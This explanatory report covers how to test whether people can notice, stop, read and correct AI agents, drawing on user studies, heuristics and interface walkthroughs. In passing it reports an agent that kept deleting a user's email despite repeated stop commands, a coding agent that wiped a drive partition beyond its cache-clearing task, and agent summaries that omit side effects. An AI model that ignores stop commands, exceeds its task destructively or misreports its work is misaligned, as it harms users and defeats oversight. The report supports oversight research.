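# Testing whether people can stop, read and correct AI agents: usability and accessibility evaluation of agent interfaces

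## What an agent interface asks of its user

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal a user has set, without the user directing each one. A chatbot might draft an email for someone to copy and send, whereas an agent opens the mailbox, chooses the message, writes the reply and sends it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, treat the difference as a matter of degree that depends on how much work the system completes between one point of human involvement and the next.

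People now give agents access to their email, calendars, files, web accounts and code. While an agent works, its user may be watching, busy with something else, or away from any screen. Usability and accessibility evaluation of agent interfaces tests whether people in those situations, including disabled people, can notice that an agent has gone wrong, interrupt it, find out what it did and redirect it.

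### Tidying an inbox

Google and OpenAI both introduce their agents with the task of tidying an inbox. In the first example on Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the agent, Gemini Spark, summarises or archives newsletters and unsubscribes the user from mailing lists. In the first exercise in OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work*, ChatGPT sorts twelve invented emails into newsletters, promotions and product updates, and after a simulated approval it confirms that it has unsubscribed.

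Suppose a user has several thousand messages in their inbox and wants to get rid of the newsletters. They first describe the task in ordinary language in the request box, a text field. "Tidy my inbox" could mean labelling, archiving or deleting, and it doesn't specify whether a monthly bank statement counts as clutter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, advises against such vague prompts and gives "Check my email and handle everything" as the example to avoid.

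Many agents then show a plan. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers a predecessor of Spark, describes a plan that the user can change by typing another instruction. The user presses Confirm or Decline for each task or for all tasks at once. Nothing in the mailbox has changed yet, so a misunderstanding wastes only the time it takes to read the plan. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that frees up storage by deleting files nobody has opened for a while, including project documents that the owner meant to review first. If the agent had first shown a plan that named those files, the owner could have objected.

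Once the agent starts, the user can follow its work through the trace, the displayed record of its plans, actions, screenshots and summaries. Spark shows the trace in a side panel, which lists completed, current and planned steps and the files the agent read or updated. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified step-by-step displays like this as one of six design patterns. They caution that the displayed reasoning may not match the process that produced the action, and that the right amount of detail is hard to set. For example, "Archiving newsletters" doesn't show which senders the agent has chosen, but most people won't read a list of four hundred subject lines.

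An agent sometimes shows an approval prompt, which requests the user's permission before the agent acts. Google designed Spark to ask before it takes certain actions, such as sending communications, modifying the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a similar rule for actions that may be difficult to undo or that commit the user financially or legally. Both companies are describing intended behavior, and Google adds that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against every risk. A prompt's usefulness also depends on how well the user can judge the action from it. For example, "Unsubscribe from 31 lists?" with a Confirm button requires the user to decide about 31 senders without seeing who they are.

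A stop control is any means of ending an agent's work in progress, such as a button, a key, a spoken word or a typed command. Spark has more than one. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel stops only the web browsing, and Gemini may then continue in a remote browser, switch to another tool or abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click the Stop button in the Spark text box.

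The agent finishes with its own report of its work, perhaps "Archived 412 newsletters and unsubscribed from 31 lists". Bansal and colleagues say that the user then needs to establish whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it changed anything else along the way. The report could give the correct number of newsletters but omit a new filter that will archive all future mail from the user's landlord. The user would have to look in the mailbox to find that out.

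### Stop, pause, takeover and undo

A user who sees invoices disappearing along with the newsletters might use any of four controls, and each would leave the inbox in a different state.

| Control | What it does | Result in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the agent's work in progress | The agent archives nothing more; the invoices it has already archived stay in the archive |
| Pause | Halts the work but keeps it, so that it can resume | The user checks a doubtful sender and then lets the agent continue |
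| Takeover | Lets the user operate the browser or program directly in the agent's place | The user picks out the remaining newsletters by hand |
| Undo | Reverses the effect of an action already taken | The invoices return to the inbox |

The early literature on interface agents already recommended that users be able to call up and dismiss an agent directly, according to *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025). *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists four separate oversight mechanisms that designers have to build deliberately: previewing the plan, confirming a step, interrupting or taking over, and explaining an action.

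Thomas Herrmann, in the book chapter *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which terminates a process, from an intervention after which the automation can resume. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself can pause it until a group of small children has passed, then let it finish. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, a pause will not help because the car would resume on the same path, so the driver takes over and parks by hand. Herrmann also requires that users can clearly tell when the automation has resumed.

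Software can blur this distinction. An alarmed user might turn Spark off in the settings, expecting this to end its tasks permanently. According to Google, this only pauses the user's tasks and schedules, and Gemini resumes them automatically when the user turns Spark back on.

Either the agent or the user can initiate a takeover. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an early browser agent that asks the user to take over, mainly for passwords and payment details. To correct a mistake, the user has to take over the browser without being asked. Spark allows that at any time, and the user hands control back with a button labelled "Go back to Gemini". Feng and colleagues point out that interruption and takeover both depend on how the system treats actions already in progress. It might abort at once or finish the current step, and it may need a safe way to roll back what it has just done.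 If the agent has already sent a command to archive fifty messages, clicking Stop may not prevent any of them from being archived.

How a user can undo an agent's action depends largely on what the agent changed. For actions in Google Workspace, the company's suite of email, calendar and document services, Google tells Spark users to follow the link in the agent's confirmation and make the changes themselves in the service concerned. A deleted Gmail message stays in the trash for 30 days, after which nobody can recover it, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* gives the cancellation period for a sent message as 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. To reverse an unsubscription, the user generally has to sign up again with the sender. An agent tidying an inbox may take all three kinds of action in one short run, so the user may have a month to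 reverse some and only seconds to reverse others.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an operation can be undone only if it preserved what is needed to reverse it. In one of their cases, a coding agent clearing a single project's cache deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Even a perfect stop control could not have restored those files once the command had run.

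### Usability and accessibility

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a widely used definition of usability: the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which they reach the goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use relative to the result. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their environment, including its social and organisational aspects.

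Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, and ISO states that it is not an attribute of a product. A stop button can therefore be called usable only for a specified user, purpose and setting. A person at a desk with the task panel open may stop the inbox agent in two seconds, but the same person on a bus, holding a phone in one hand, may not find the right task before the agent has finished. The purpose matters as much as the setting, since an interface that is excellent for handing over an inbox can be poor for getting it back. Satisfaction can also mislead, because a user may be pleased with an empty inbox even though the agent has removed a tax notice from it.

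Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use a product, with or without assistive technology. ISO's definition also includes both kinds of use but is broader, covering people with the widest range of needs, characteristics and capabilities. *Accessibility*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, treats accessibility, usability and inclusion as overlapping fields and stresses that accessibility should stay focused on disabled people. This focus matters in practice because a test with twenty participants who all see the screen and use a mouse can produce excellent results for a control that a blind person cannot reach.

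Assistive technologies are the software and hardware that disabled people use to work with a computer. W3C's *Tools and Techniques* lists screen readers, screen magnifiers, speech recognition, and switches for people who cannot use a keyboard or mouse. A screen reader is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Pearson's *Assistive Technology and Adaptive Strategies* explains that the braille appears on a device that raises and lowers small pins. Screen reader users usually move through a page item by item, with the keyboard or touch gestures. Other disabled people use no special equipment and rely on larger text, captions or a slower mouse pointer.

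### From noticing a problem to correcting it

To correct an agent during a run, a user has to notice a problem, find the control, stop the agent, understand what happened and correct it. In the inbox, the user spots an invoice among the archived messages, finds the Stop button that cancels the whole task, and uses it to end the archiving. The user then works out from the trace which other messages the agent moved, brings them back, and rewrites the instruction before trying again. People will not always follow this order. Someone may want to understand an odd step before deciding whether to stop the agent, which may keep archiving while they read.

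The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected suggest that these steps fail separately. Of 695 cases, 152 involved an error that nobody noticed before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible, but people had no meaningful opportunity to prevent its effect. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person did not work. In February 2026, for example, an agent kept deleting a user's Gmail messages despite repeated commands to stop. In 42 cases, people could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a remedy. An incident can belong to more than one of these groups. Because the collection covers only publicly reported cases, these counts do not show how often agents fail. About two thirds of the 695 cases involved low-autonomy systems, where a person took part in each exchange.

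Each control along this chain can be tested for whether it exists, whether the user can find it, whether it works, and whether the user understands what it does. A tester can establish that a control exists by inspecting the product, but has to watch people look for it to learn whether they can find it. The tester can learn whether it works by checking what the agent does to the mailbox after the command. To learn whether users understood it, the tester has to ask them what they believe has happened and compare their answers with the facts. ISO counts a user's inability to complete a task as a use error, but not a malfunction of the system. It prefers the term "use error" because "user error" implies that the user is to blame. The invoices are lost whether the user never finds the Stop button or the button does nothing, but the two failures need different remedies.

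Users can misunderstand a control even when it is easy to find and works as described. Spark's Stop button in the Chrome side panel sits beside the browsing it halts, where a user might well look first, and it may work exactly as Google describes. Yet a user who thinks it cancels the whole task will walk away while the agent continues by another route. OpenAI writes in *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* that users decide what the agent can access and when it needs their approval. This is evidence that the controls exist, but not that users can find them, that they work, or that users understand what they do.

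The answers can also differ between users. Google's instructions for taking over Spark's remote browser tell the user to hover over the browser window and then click "Take over task", and the instructions for pausing a schedule also begin with hovering. People hover with a mouse, so a tester would have to establish whether someone who uses a keyboard, switch or screen reader can reach those buttons another way. Until then, the tester does not even know whether the control exists for that person.

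## How a user test of an agent differs from a test of ordinary software

In an ordinary usability test, a researcher watches one person at a time use the product for realistic tasks. To test an email program, the researcher might ask each participant to find last month's phone bill and forward it to an accountant. Participants usually think aloud, saying what they are looking for and what they expect to happen. The researcher notes whether they complete the task, how long they take and what errors they make.

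Afterwards the participants often fill in a questionnaire, commonly the System Usability Scale (SUS). They rate how far they agree with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use". Half of the statements are favourable to the product and half are unfavourable. The researcher gives each answer 0 to 4 points, with 4 for the answer most favourable to the product, and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. A participant who chooses the middle answer every time gets a score of 50.

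These methods suit software that acts only when the user tells it to. The email program doesn't forward anything until the participant presses Send, every participant sees the same screens, and both the participant and the researcher can tell whether the right bill was sent.

### What an agent changes

An agent keeps working while its user does nothing. In a test of ordinary email software, a participant who sits still is stuck or thinking. When an agent is tidying the inbox, the participant may be right to sit still, or may be letting the agent remove invoices by mistake, and the two look the same on a recording. Time and completion rates are also harder to interpret, because most of the recorded time is the agent's working time and the agent may complete the task without the participant understanding any of it.

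Two runs of the same agent can also differ, even with identical instructions. The agent may start with different senders or take another route through a website, so one participant might have a minute to react to a mistake while the next has three seconds. If only the first participant stops the agent, the difference may have nothing to do with the interface.

A test of whether people can control an agent usually requires the agent to fail, which happens rarely. If the agent behaves well for the whole session, nobody needs the stop control, and the researcher learns nothing about it.

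Even when a failure occurs, the participant may not know the right answer. People can recognise their own phone bill, but they can't easily tell whether an agent has picked the best of forty hotels. They also may not know whether "Northgate Services" sends junk or rent notices if the researcher has filled the mailbox with invented messages.

Mentioning the stop control to get people to use it biases the test. Participants who are told to "press Stop if the agent makes a mistake" learn that there is a Stop button and that a mistake is probably coming. The test then measures how fast they react to a problem they were waiting for. Thinking aloud has a similar but milder effect, because a person who has to describe the screen keeps looking at it.

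### How many participants a rare fault takes

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a simple formula to data from eleven evaluations of user interfaces. Let p be the chance that one participant exposes a particular problem. The chance that at least one of n participants exposes it is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one participant fails to expose the problem, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n participants fail. The average p was 0.31, with a range from 0.12 to 0.58. That average combines five user tests with six inspections in which evaluators judged an interface without test users. With p = 0.31, five participants would all miss the problem about 16% of the time (0.69⁵), so at least one would expose it about 84% of the time.

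Nielsen and Landauer point out that a user test finds a problem only if a participant experiences it and the researcher notices. With an agent, the fault also has to arise during the participant's run. Suppose the inbox agent archives an invoice in one run in five, and a participant who gets such a run exposes the problem with the usual probability of 0.31. If each participant does one run, the probability that a given participant exposes the problem is 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.062. Five participants then have only about a 27% chance of exposing it, compared with 84% if the fault arose in every run. Reaching 84% takes about 29 participants, or about 600 if the fault arises in one run in a hundred.

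The formula assumes that the chance of finding a problem in one session does not depend on what happened in earlier sessions. Nielsen and Landauer also treat different problems as independent of one another, though they concede that some user difficulties tend to occur together. Sessions in an agent test are less likely to be independent, because they all share one model and often the same websites. If a website blocks the agent only on Tuesday, every participant that day meets the failure and no one on Wednesday does. Ten such sessions give less information about the fault than ten independent ones.

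In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) used the 31% figure to recommend testing with no more than five users and running as many of these small tests as the budget allows. The advice became well known, but others soon disputed it. SIGCHI Bulletin's *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001) described a study by Jared Spool and colleagues in which 18 users found less than half of a website's predicted problems. According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, the first five users in that study revealed 35% of the problems that the larger group found.

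Part of the disagreement concerns the use of an average. Woolrych and Cockton, in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, object that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about individual differences in how problems come to light. In some of their own data, it held for a simple count of problems but not when they considered frequency and severity. In an invented example, half of a product's problems have a p of 0.6 and the other half a p of 0.02. Using the average of 0.31, the formula predicts that five users would expose 84% of the problems. They would actually expose about 54%, including nearly all of the easy ones but only one in ten of the hard ones.

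*Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, by the usability research firm MeasuringU, defends a narrower version of the rule. Five users find about 85% of the more obvious problems, those that affect more than a third of users, and a tester who changes the users or the tasks has to start again. This is good enough for a team that plans to fix what it finds and test again next month. It is much less useful for testing whether people can stop an agent, where one uncommon fault may matter more than all the obvious ones. In MeasuringU's example of an election ballot that would confuse one voter in ten, a test with five users has only about a 40% chance of exposing the problem. Choosing a sample size for a pass decision is a separate calculation, which belongs with the question of what counts as passing.

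### Making the failure happen

A tester can plant a fault instead of waiting for a rare one to occur. A seeded error is a mistake that the tester puts into an agent's run to see whether participants catch it. If every participant's run contains the mistake, p returns to 0.31 in the example above, and five people again have an 84% chance of exposing the problem.

To seed an error in the inbox task, the designer fills a mailbox and writes down the correct outcome for every message. The designer then picks a plausible mistake, such as archiving an invoice from a shop that also sends newsletters, and decides when it will happen, what the first visible sign will be and when it will take effect. Participants have to know enough to recognise the mistake, so their instructions might mention in passing that they send this shop's invoices to an accountant. A few trial sessions will show whether the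 mistake is too easy or impossible to spot. The designer also has to decide in advance what counts as catching it, choosing from several measures of error detection.

Seeding errors makes failures unrealistically common. After the first mistake, participants start looking for the next one, so each person's first seeded error gives the cleanest result. Mixing in runs without errors slows this learning but doesn't prevent it. The designer may also seed a mistake that is easy to imagine but that the agent would never make.

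Replay deals with that last difficulty by using mistakes the agent has really made. The tester records the agent's screen, trace and timing as it works, picks a recording that contains a fault, and plays it to every participant through the normal interface. Everyone sees the same fault at the same moment, so the tester can fairly compare two designs of the trace or the stop button. However, participants can't phrase the request themselves, and the recording can't respond to them. If someone presses Stop, the tester can log the time and freeze the picture, but won't learn what the agent would have done next. Replay is therefore a good way to test noticing and reading, but a poor way to test stopping and correcting.

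In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher secretly plays the agent. The participant types an instruction, and the researcher carries it out by mouse and keyboard from another room while the participant watches the pointer move. The researcher can make a planned mistake on cue and still react sensibly to an unexpected correction.

A researcher who plays the agent in a user test doesn't work or fail quite as a model does. A cooperative researcher stops when asked, so the method can't measure a real product's stop latency, the time between the user's stop command and the agent's last effect on the outside world. Human operators also vary from session to session. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), researchers played assistants that advised people using engineering design software. The operators had some freedom in how they played the part,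 and in some sessions a second researcher helped. This flexibility works well for exploring design ideas, but a comparison between two stop buttons needs a strict script.

### Making the setting more realistic

People paid to use an agent in a test will watch it more closely than most people would at home. A distracting second task brings the test closer to ordinary use. For example, participants might answer customer questions in one window while the agent tidies an inbox in another, and the researcher scores both tasks. But the results depend on how demanding the researcher makes the second task. Almost any warning will look useless if the task is very demanding, while an easy one leaves people free to watch the agent. Participants may also neglect whichever task they think the researcher cares about less.

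Errors planted for the test must not harm anyone, so the agent needs mailboxes, shop logins and payment cards that exist only for the test. The tester can then let a wrong purchase or deletion go through. But participants have little reason to worry about a stranger's invoices or invented money, and they don't know from experience which senders matter. A participant who misses a mistake in a test mailbox might have caught it at once in their own. Another might press Stop more freely because nothing valuable is at risk.

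Repeated sessions can reveal problems that a single visit can't. Over several weeks, the novelty wears off and people settle into habits, such as approving prompts without reading them. The tester can also space the seeded errors further apart, which makes them more like real failures. Repeated sessions take more time and money, though, and some participants will drop out. If the company updates the agent halfway through, the later sessions test a different product.

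A test of whether people notice an agent's error and stop it doesn't work if the instructions reveal its purpose. The researcher can give participants the product's own introductory screens and an ordinary goal, without mentioning stopping. Once the planted error has passed, the researcher can ask them directly to stop the agent. Someone who succeeds only when asked probably had trouble noticing the problem, whereas someone who still can't stop it has trouble with the control itself. An ethics committee should approve the deception beforehand, and the researcher should explain it to participants at the end.

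### Apple's simulated agent

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Wizard-of-Oz study with 20 Apple employees. The participants were engineers, designers and product managers who had all seen, read about or used such agents. A researcher in a separate room played a browser agent over a video call, while the participant typed requests into a mock chat window and watched the researcher's actions on a web page. An interrupt button stopped the "agent" and put the message "agent interrupted" in the chat.

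Ten participants looked for holiday accommodation on Airbnb's website, and the other ten shopped on Apple's. The researchers planted two kinds of error. In one, the agent got stuck in a loop because it couldn't find an option, such as waterfront homes or a yellow iPad mini. In the other, it ran smoothly but chose the wrong dates or warranty. Both errors went against an explicit request, so participants had the information to recognise them. Other tasks involved an ambiguous request, a payment, and a customer service chat that the agent opened by itself.

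Many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they often wanted to give it a new command afterwards. One participant, for example, wanted to tell the agent to forget about the colour yellow and move on. A button that only ends the task would serve people badly when they want to redirect the agent. The paper doesn't report how many participants interrupted the agent or how long they took. It is good evidence that people will use an interrupt button when they see a problem, but it doesn't show how often they would notice one in time.

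The set-up probably made noticing easier, because participants watched the agent while thinking aloud and each session had begun with questions about the challenges and concerns they had encountered with agents. Participants generally agreed that in real life they would be unlikely to follow an agent in detail, because using one that way would save little time or energy. One said that an interrupt button was "definitely not enough" for users who weren't staring at the screen. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated agent may not reproduce the effects of a real model's performance and delays, and that employees may have given socially desirable answers. They did not examine accessibility, and they recommend that later studies include disabled people.

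### Operator and Manus

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) tested real products at Carnegie Mellon University, using the 2025 desktop versions of OpenAI's Operator and of Manus, a general-purpose agent that can also operate a computer. By September 2025 OpenAI had merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, so the results describe an early generation of these interfaces.

The 31 participants lived in the United States. None had used an AI agent before, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each attempted two tasks in an hour-long video call, with 20 minutes for each. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers chose tasks in which people would have a personal interest, and they supplied the logins for both agents. Participants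 thought aloud and completed the SUS after each task.

This produced 62 attempts, with the following average scores:

| Task | Attempts with Operator | Operator SUS | Attempts with Manus | Manus SUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 10 | 88.8 | 10 | 78.0 |
| Slide making | 10 | 69.8 | 13 | 90.6 |
| Spending the $2,000 | 9 | 84.2 | 10 | 71.2 |

The scores come from the conference version, *Why Johnny can’t use agents* (2026). The 2025 paper gives 69.2 for slide making with Operator, but the difference is unimportant. MeasuringU found an average SUS score of 68 across 500 products, so all six combinations scored above average.

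Yet 14 of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many users did not recognise these errors when they happened. Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Participants blamed the websites, their computer's security settings or themselves. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Many reworded their requests repeatedly until the interviewer stepped in, help they would not have at home. Shome and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 overlooked their errors or how the errors were split between the two products.

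Participants also wanted more control during the run. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long the agent worked on each request. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working and displayed a message inviting them, but some people missed the message or feared that a new instruction would derail the agent or lose its progress. Participants may ask for a control that the product already has, and the researchers' list of labels for comments includes one for wanting a feature that exists but that the user can't find. To tell whether a control is missing or just hard to find, testers need to list the available controls before the sessions begin.

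Participants misread one control they found. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked users to "Take Over" so they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand control back. One participant thought Operator was asking her to make the slides herself: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

### Why the high scores did not establish control

John Brooke developed the System Usability Scale (SUS) at Digital Equipment Co. and describes it in *SUS: A Retrospective* as a quick measure of how people perceive a system's usability. According to the HRI Scale Database, a university review of questionnaires, his original paper reported no test of reliability or validity, though researchers have since studied the scale extensively. Its statements, reproduced in the *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator*, concern matters such as complexity, consistency and ease of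 learning, but none is about stopping the system or noticing its mistakes. A user who hasn't noticed a wrong action can sincerely agree with the statement "I felt very confident using the system".

Researchers disagree about how closely such ratings follow performance in general. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law analysed the raw data of 73 studies and found a correlation of only 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sauro and Lewis (2009) followed up this finding in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*. Their figure for ratings made straight after a task was 0.51, according to Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* MeasuringU's *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale* puts the correlation with task performance at 0.2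 to 0.3 for questionnaires given at the end of a test, most of them the SUS. Squaring those values shows that the scores account for about 4% to 9% of the variation in performance.

Even the highest of these figures would not make a SUS score evidence of control, because task completion doesn't measure control either. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a participant could get a good itinerary without needing to interrupt the agent. The score did fall when the agent visibly failed. Online presentation software frequently blocked Operator during the slide-making task, which received the lowest score of the six. But an agent that fails visibly is less dangerous than one that produces a pleasing result and also does something the user hasn't seen. Shome and colleagues add that novelty may explain part of the enthusiasm, and that participants were charitable even when they couldn't complete the task.

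The Social Science Research Council's summary of Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The Carnegie Mellon interviews revealed difficulties with all four, yet the scores mostly ranged from good to excellent. The participant who wanted a stop button also said, "This is worth it in every sense of the word", and the one who wanted a pause button praised the agent's work as comprehensive and thorough.

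## Inspecting an agent interface without test users

A careful evaluator can find some faults in an agent's controls in an afternoon without test users, such as a missing pause button or two "Stop" buttons that halt different things. Evaluators mainly use two methods. In a heuristic evaluation, they check the interface against a list of usability principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, they follow one task step by step and ask where a user would go wrong.

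### How a heuristic evaluation works

The team begins by deciding who the users are and in what setting they use the product. DePaul University's *Heuristic Evaluation* recommends three or four evaluators. *Overview of Heuristic Evaluation* warns that small samples of data can hide significant problems. A trace that is easy to read for twelve emails may be useless for four thousand, so the evaluators would also need a realistically full mailbox to inspect the inbox agent.

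Each evaluator then inspects the interface alone and records where each problem occurs, which principle it violates and why it matters. According to *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, evaluators may talk to each other only after everyone has finished, which keeps their judgements independent.

Evaluators also rate how serious each problem is. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) gives the usual scale. A 0 means that the evaluator doesn't consider it a usability problem, 1 is cosmetic, 2 is minor, 3 is major, and 4 is a catastrophe that the team must fix before release.

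Finally, the team merges the lists. Suppose one evaluator of the inbox agent writes that "Stop in the browser panel leaves the task running", and another writes that "the two Stop buttons do different things". These are the same problem, so the team combines them. One evaluator may have rated it 2 because the other Stop button is close by, while the second rated it 4 because a user who walks away could lose invoices. The team has to agree on a rating, which is easier if both evaluators wrote down their reasons.

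An inspection needs several evaluators because different people find different problems. Agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65% across inspection and testing methods, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. Zhong and colleagues cite an early study in which single evaluators found 20% to 50% of the problems and groups of five found 55% to 90%. A second evaluator should therefore inspect an agent's stop control even if the first finds nothing wrong with it.

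### From "clearly marked exits" to stop buttons

The stop button applies one of the nine principles that Molich and Nielsen (1990) listed in *Improving a human-computer dialogue*, "Provide Clearly Marked Exits". They wrote that users often choose a function by mistake and need an "emergency exit" that gets them out without a long exchange with the computer.

They also showed that professionals easily miss such problems. In a contest in the Danish edition of *Computerworld*, 77 entrants, many of them working designers and programmers, looked for problems in a simple telephone directory program. On average they found 37% of its 30 problems and 44% of the eight serious ones.

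Nielsen revised the list after a statistical analysis of 249 usability problems (*Ten Usability Heuristics*). The exits principle became "User control and freedom", and the version in *Nielsen's Ten Usability Heuristics* adds support for undo and redo. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the original principle to AI agents and concludes that they need a stop button.

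An agent can keep working without its user, so an evaluator has to check both that exits exist and what the agent does after the user takes each one. Closing the agent's panel, for example, gets the user out of the conversation but may not stop the agent.

The 2019 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, added advice for systems that act on uncertain guesses, such as making it easy for people to dismiss an unwanted AI service, correct it when it is wrong and learn why it acted as it did. The guidelines divide use into four stages: initially, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues keep these stages in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) but argue that the guidelines were mainly for bounded tasks such as search and recommendations. Agents raise problems that the guidelines don't fully cover, including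 long periods of shared control and recovery from complex failures.

### Nine agents and 14 principles

Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University derived a new list of principles from 106 research papers. The first three authors each tried a draft on current agents, and the team cut the list from 15 principles to 14. Five of these directly concern stopping an agent, reading its record or correcting its work.

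| Principle | What it requires | What an evaluator could check in the inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Negotiate shared control | The user can override or adjust the agent's initiative at any point | Whether the user can halt or redirect the archiving partway through |
| 5. Make intent transparent | The agent shows its reasoning and intentions in suitable detail | Whether the trace names the senders it is about to archive |
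| 12. Support shared repair | Agent and user share the work of recovering from a misunderstanding | Whether the user can explain that invoices aren't newsletters without starting again |
| 13. Tailor recovery to failure type | The agent gives priority to avoiding the most costly errors | Whether it takes more care over deleting a message than over leaving one in the inbox |
| 14. Combine cognitive and affective repair | The agent explains what went wrong and acknowledges the mistake | Whether it identifies the messages it wrongly archived |

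An evaluation published in June 2026 covered nine products, including ChatGPT, Manus and the coding agent Claude Code. Three evaluators took part, spending about an hour and a half on each product. They used each product first as a newcomer would and then as a returning user would. For each principle that applied, they noted examples and gave a rating from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). Afterwards the team met to resolve disagreements.

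ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, followed by Claude Chat at +0.64 and Claude Code at +0.43. The companion service Character.ai had the lowest, at −0.36. Across the nine products, the evaluators rated the prevention of unhealthy dependency lowest, at an average of −1.22. Products most consistently followed the principles for the interaction itself, which include shared control and transparency.

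These averages are a poor measure of control because they also include ratings of qualities such as warmth, memory and human likeness. ChatGPT's average of +1.14, for example, doesn't show that its stop button works. Some of the products also do very little on the user's behalf, such as Consensus, a search engine for academic papers. Each published rating comes from one evaluator, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between evaluators. The gap between Claude Chat and Claude Code would have disappeared if an evaluator had changed three of the 14 ratings by one point each.

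The evaluators had particular trouble assessing how agents recover from failures. They judged the principle about tailoring recovery applicable to only four of the nine products, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of seeing an agent recover without setting up a failure. Seeding an error would let evaluators observe the recovery, as it does in a user test.

### Walking through a stop

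The cognitive walkthrough developed from work that Clayton Lewis, Peter Polson and colleagues presented at the same conference as Molich and Nielsen, according to UX Mastery's *how to run an heuristic evaluation*. The evaluator chooses a kind of user, a task and the correct sequence of actions, then asks four questions about each action. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) lists them: will users try to achieve the right result, notice that the correct action is available, associate it with that result, and see that they have made progress?

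Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to email the new price list to forty customers, one at a time, and the agent attaches last year's list. The owner, who has never stopped this agent before, notices the mistake in the first sent email while the agent prepares the second. To stop the agent in this invented interface, the owner has to click a small "Working" label, which opens the task panel, and then click a square icon in the text box.

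The owner may not try to stop the agent. The email program displays an "Undo" link beside the message it has just sent, and the owner may try to undo that one email while the agent sends more. They may also assume that the agent will wait for approval before sending the next one. A line reading "1 of 40 sent" would show them that the agent is still sending emails.

An owner who does want to stop the agent may not see how. The panel is closed, and the "Working" label looks like a status message rather than a button. The evaluator records this as a failure and suggests keeping a stop button on screen while the agent is working.

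Once the panel is open, the owner has to work out which control stops the agent. The square icon has no label, but a button above the browser picture reads "Stop". Most people would probably choose the labeled button, which ends only the web browsing, as in Gemini Spark. The agent would then continue to send emails through another tool, even though both controls work as designed.

If the owner does click the square, it turns into an arrow and the trace ends with "Stopped". The owner can't tell whether the email in preparation went out, or which customers received the old prices. Both would be clear if the trace ended with "Stopped. 3 of 40 emails sent, none waiting" and a list of recipients.

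All of these answers depend on the evaluator's guesses about what the owner believes and notices. The four questions also leave out time, so the evaluator would give the same answers whether an agent sends an email every four seconds or every four minutes.

### Language models as inspectors

Inspection takes skilled people time, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app, and hired five experienced evaluators to inspect each app. GPT-4 found 73% of the known problems in one app and 77% in the other, while the five evaluators for each app together found 57% and 63%. GPT-4's performance also held steady from task to task, while the evaluators' declined.

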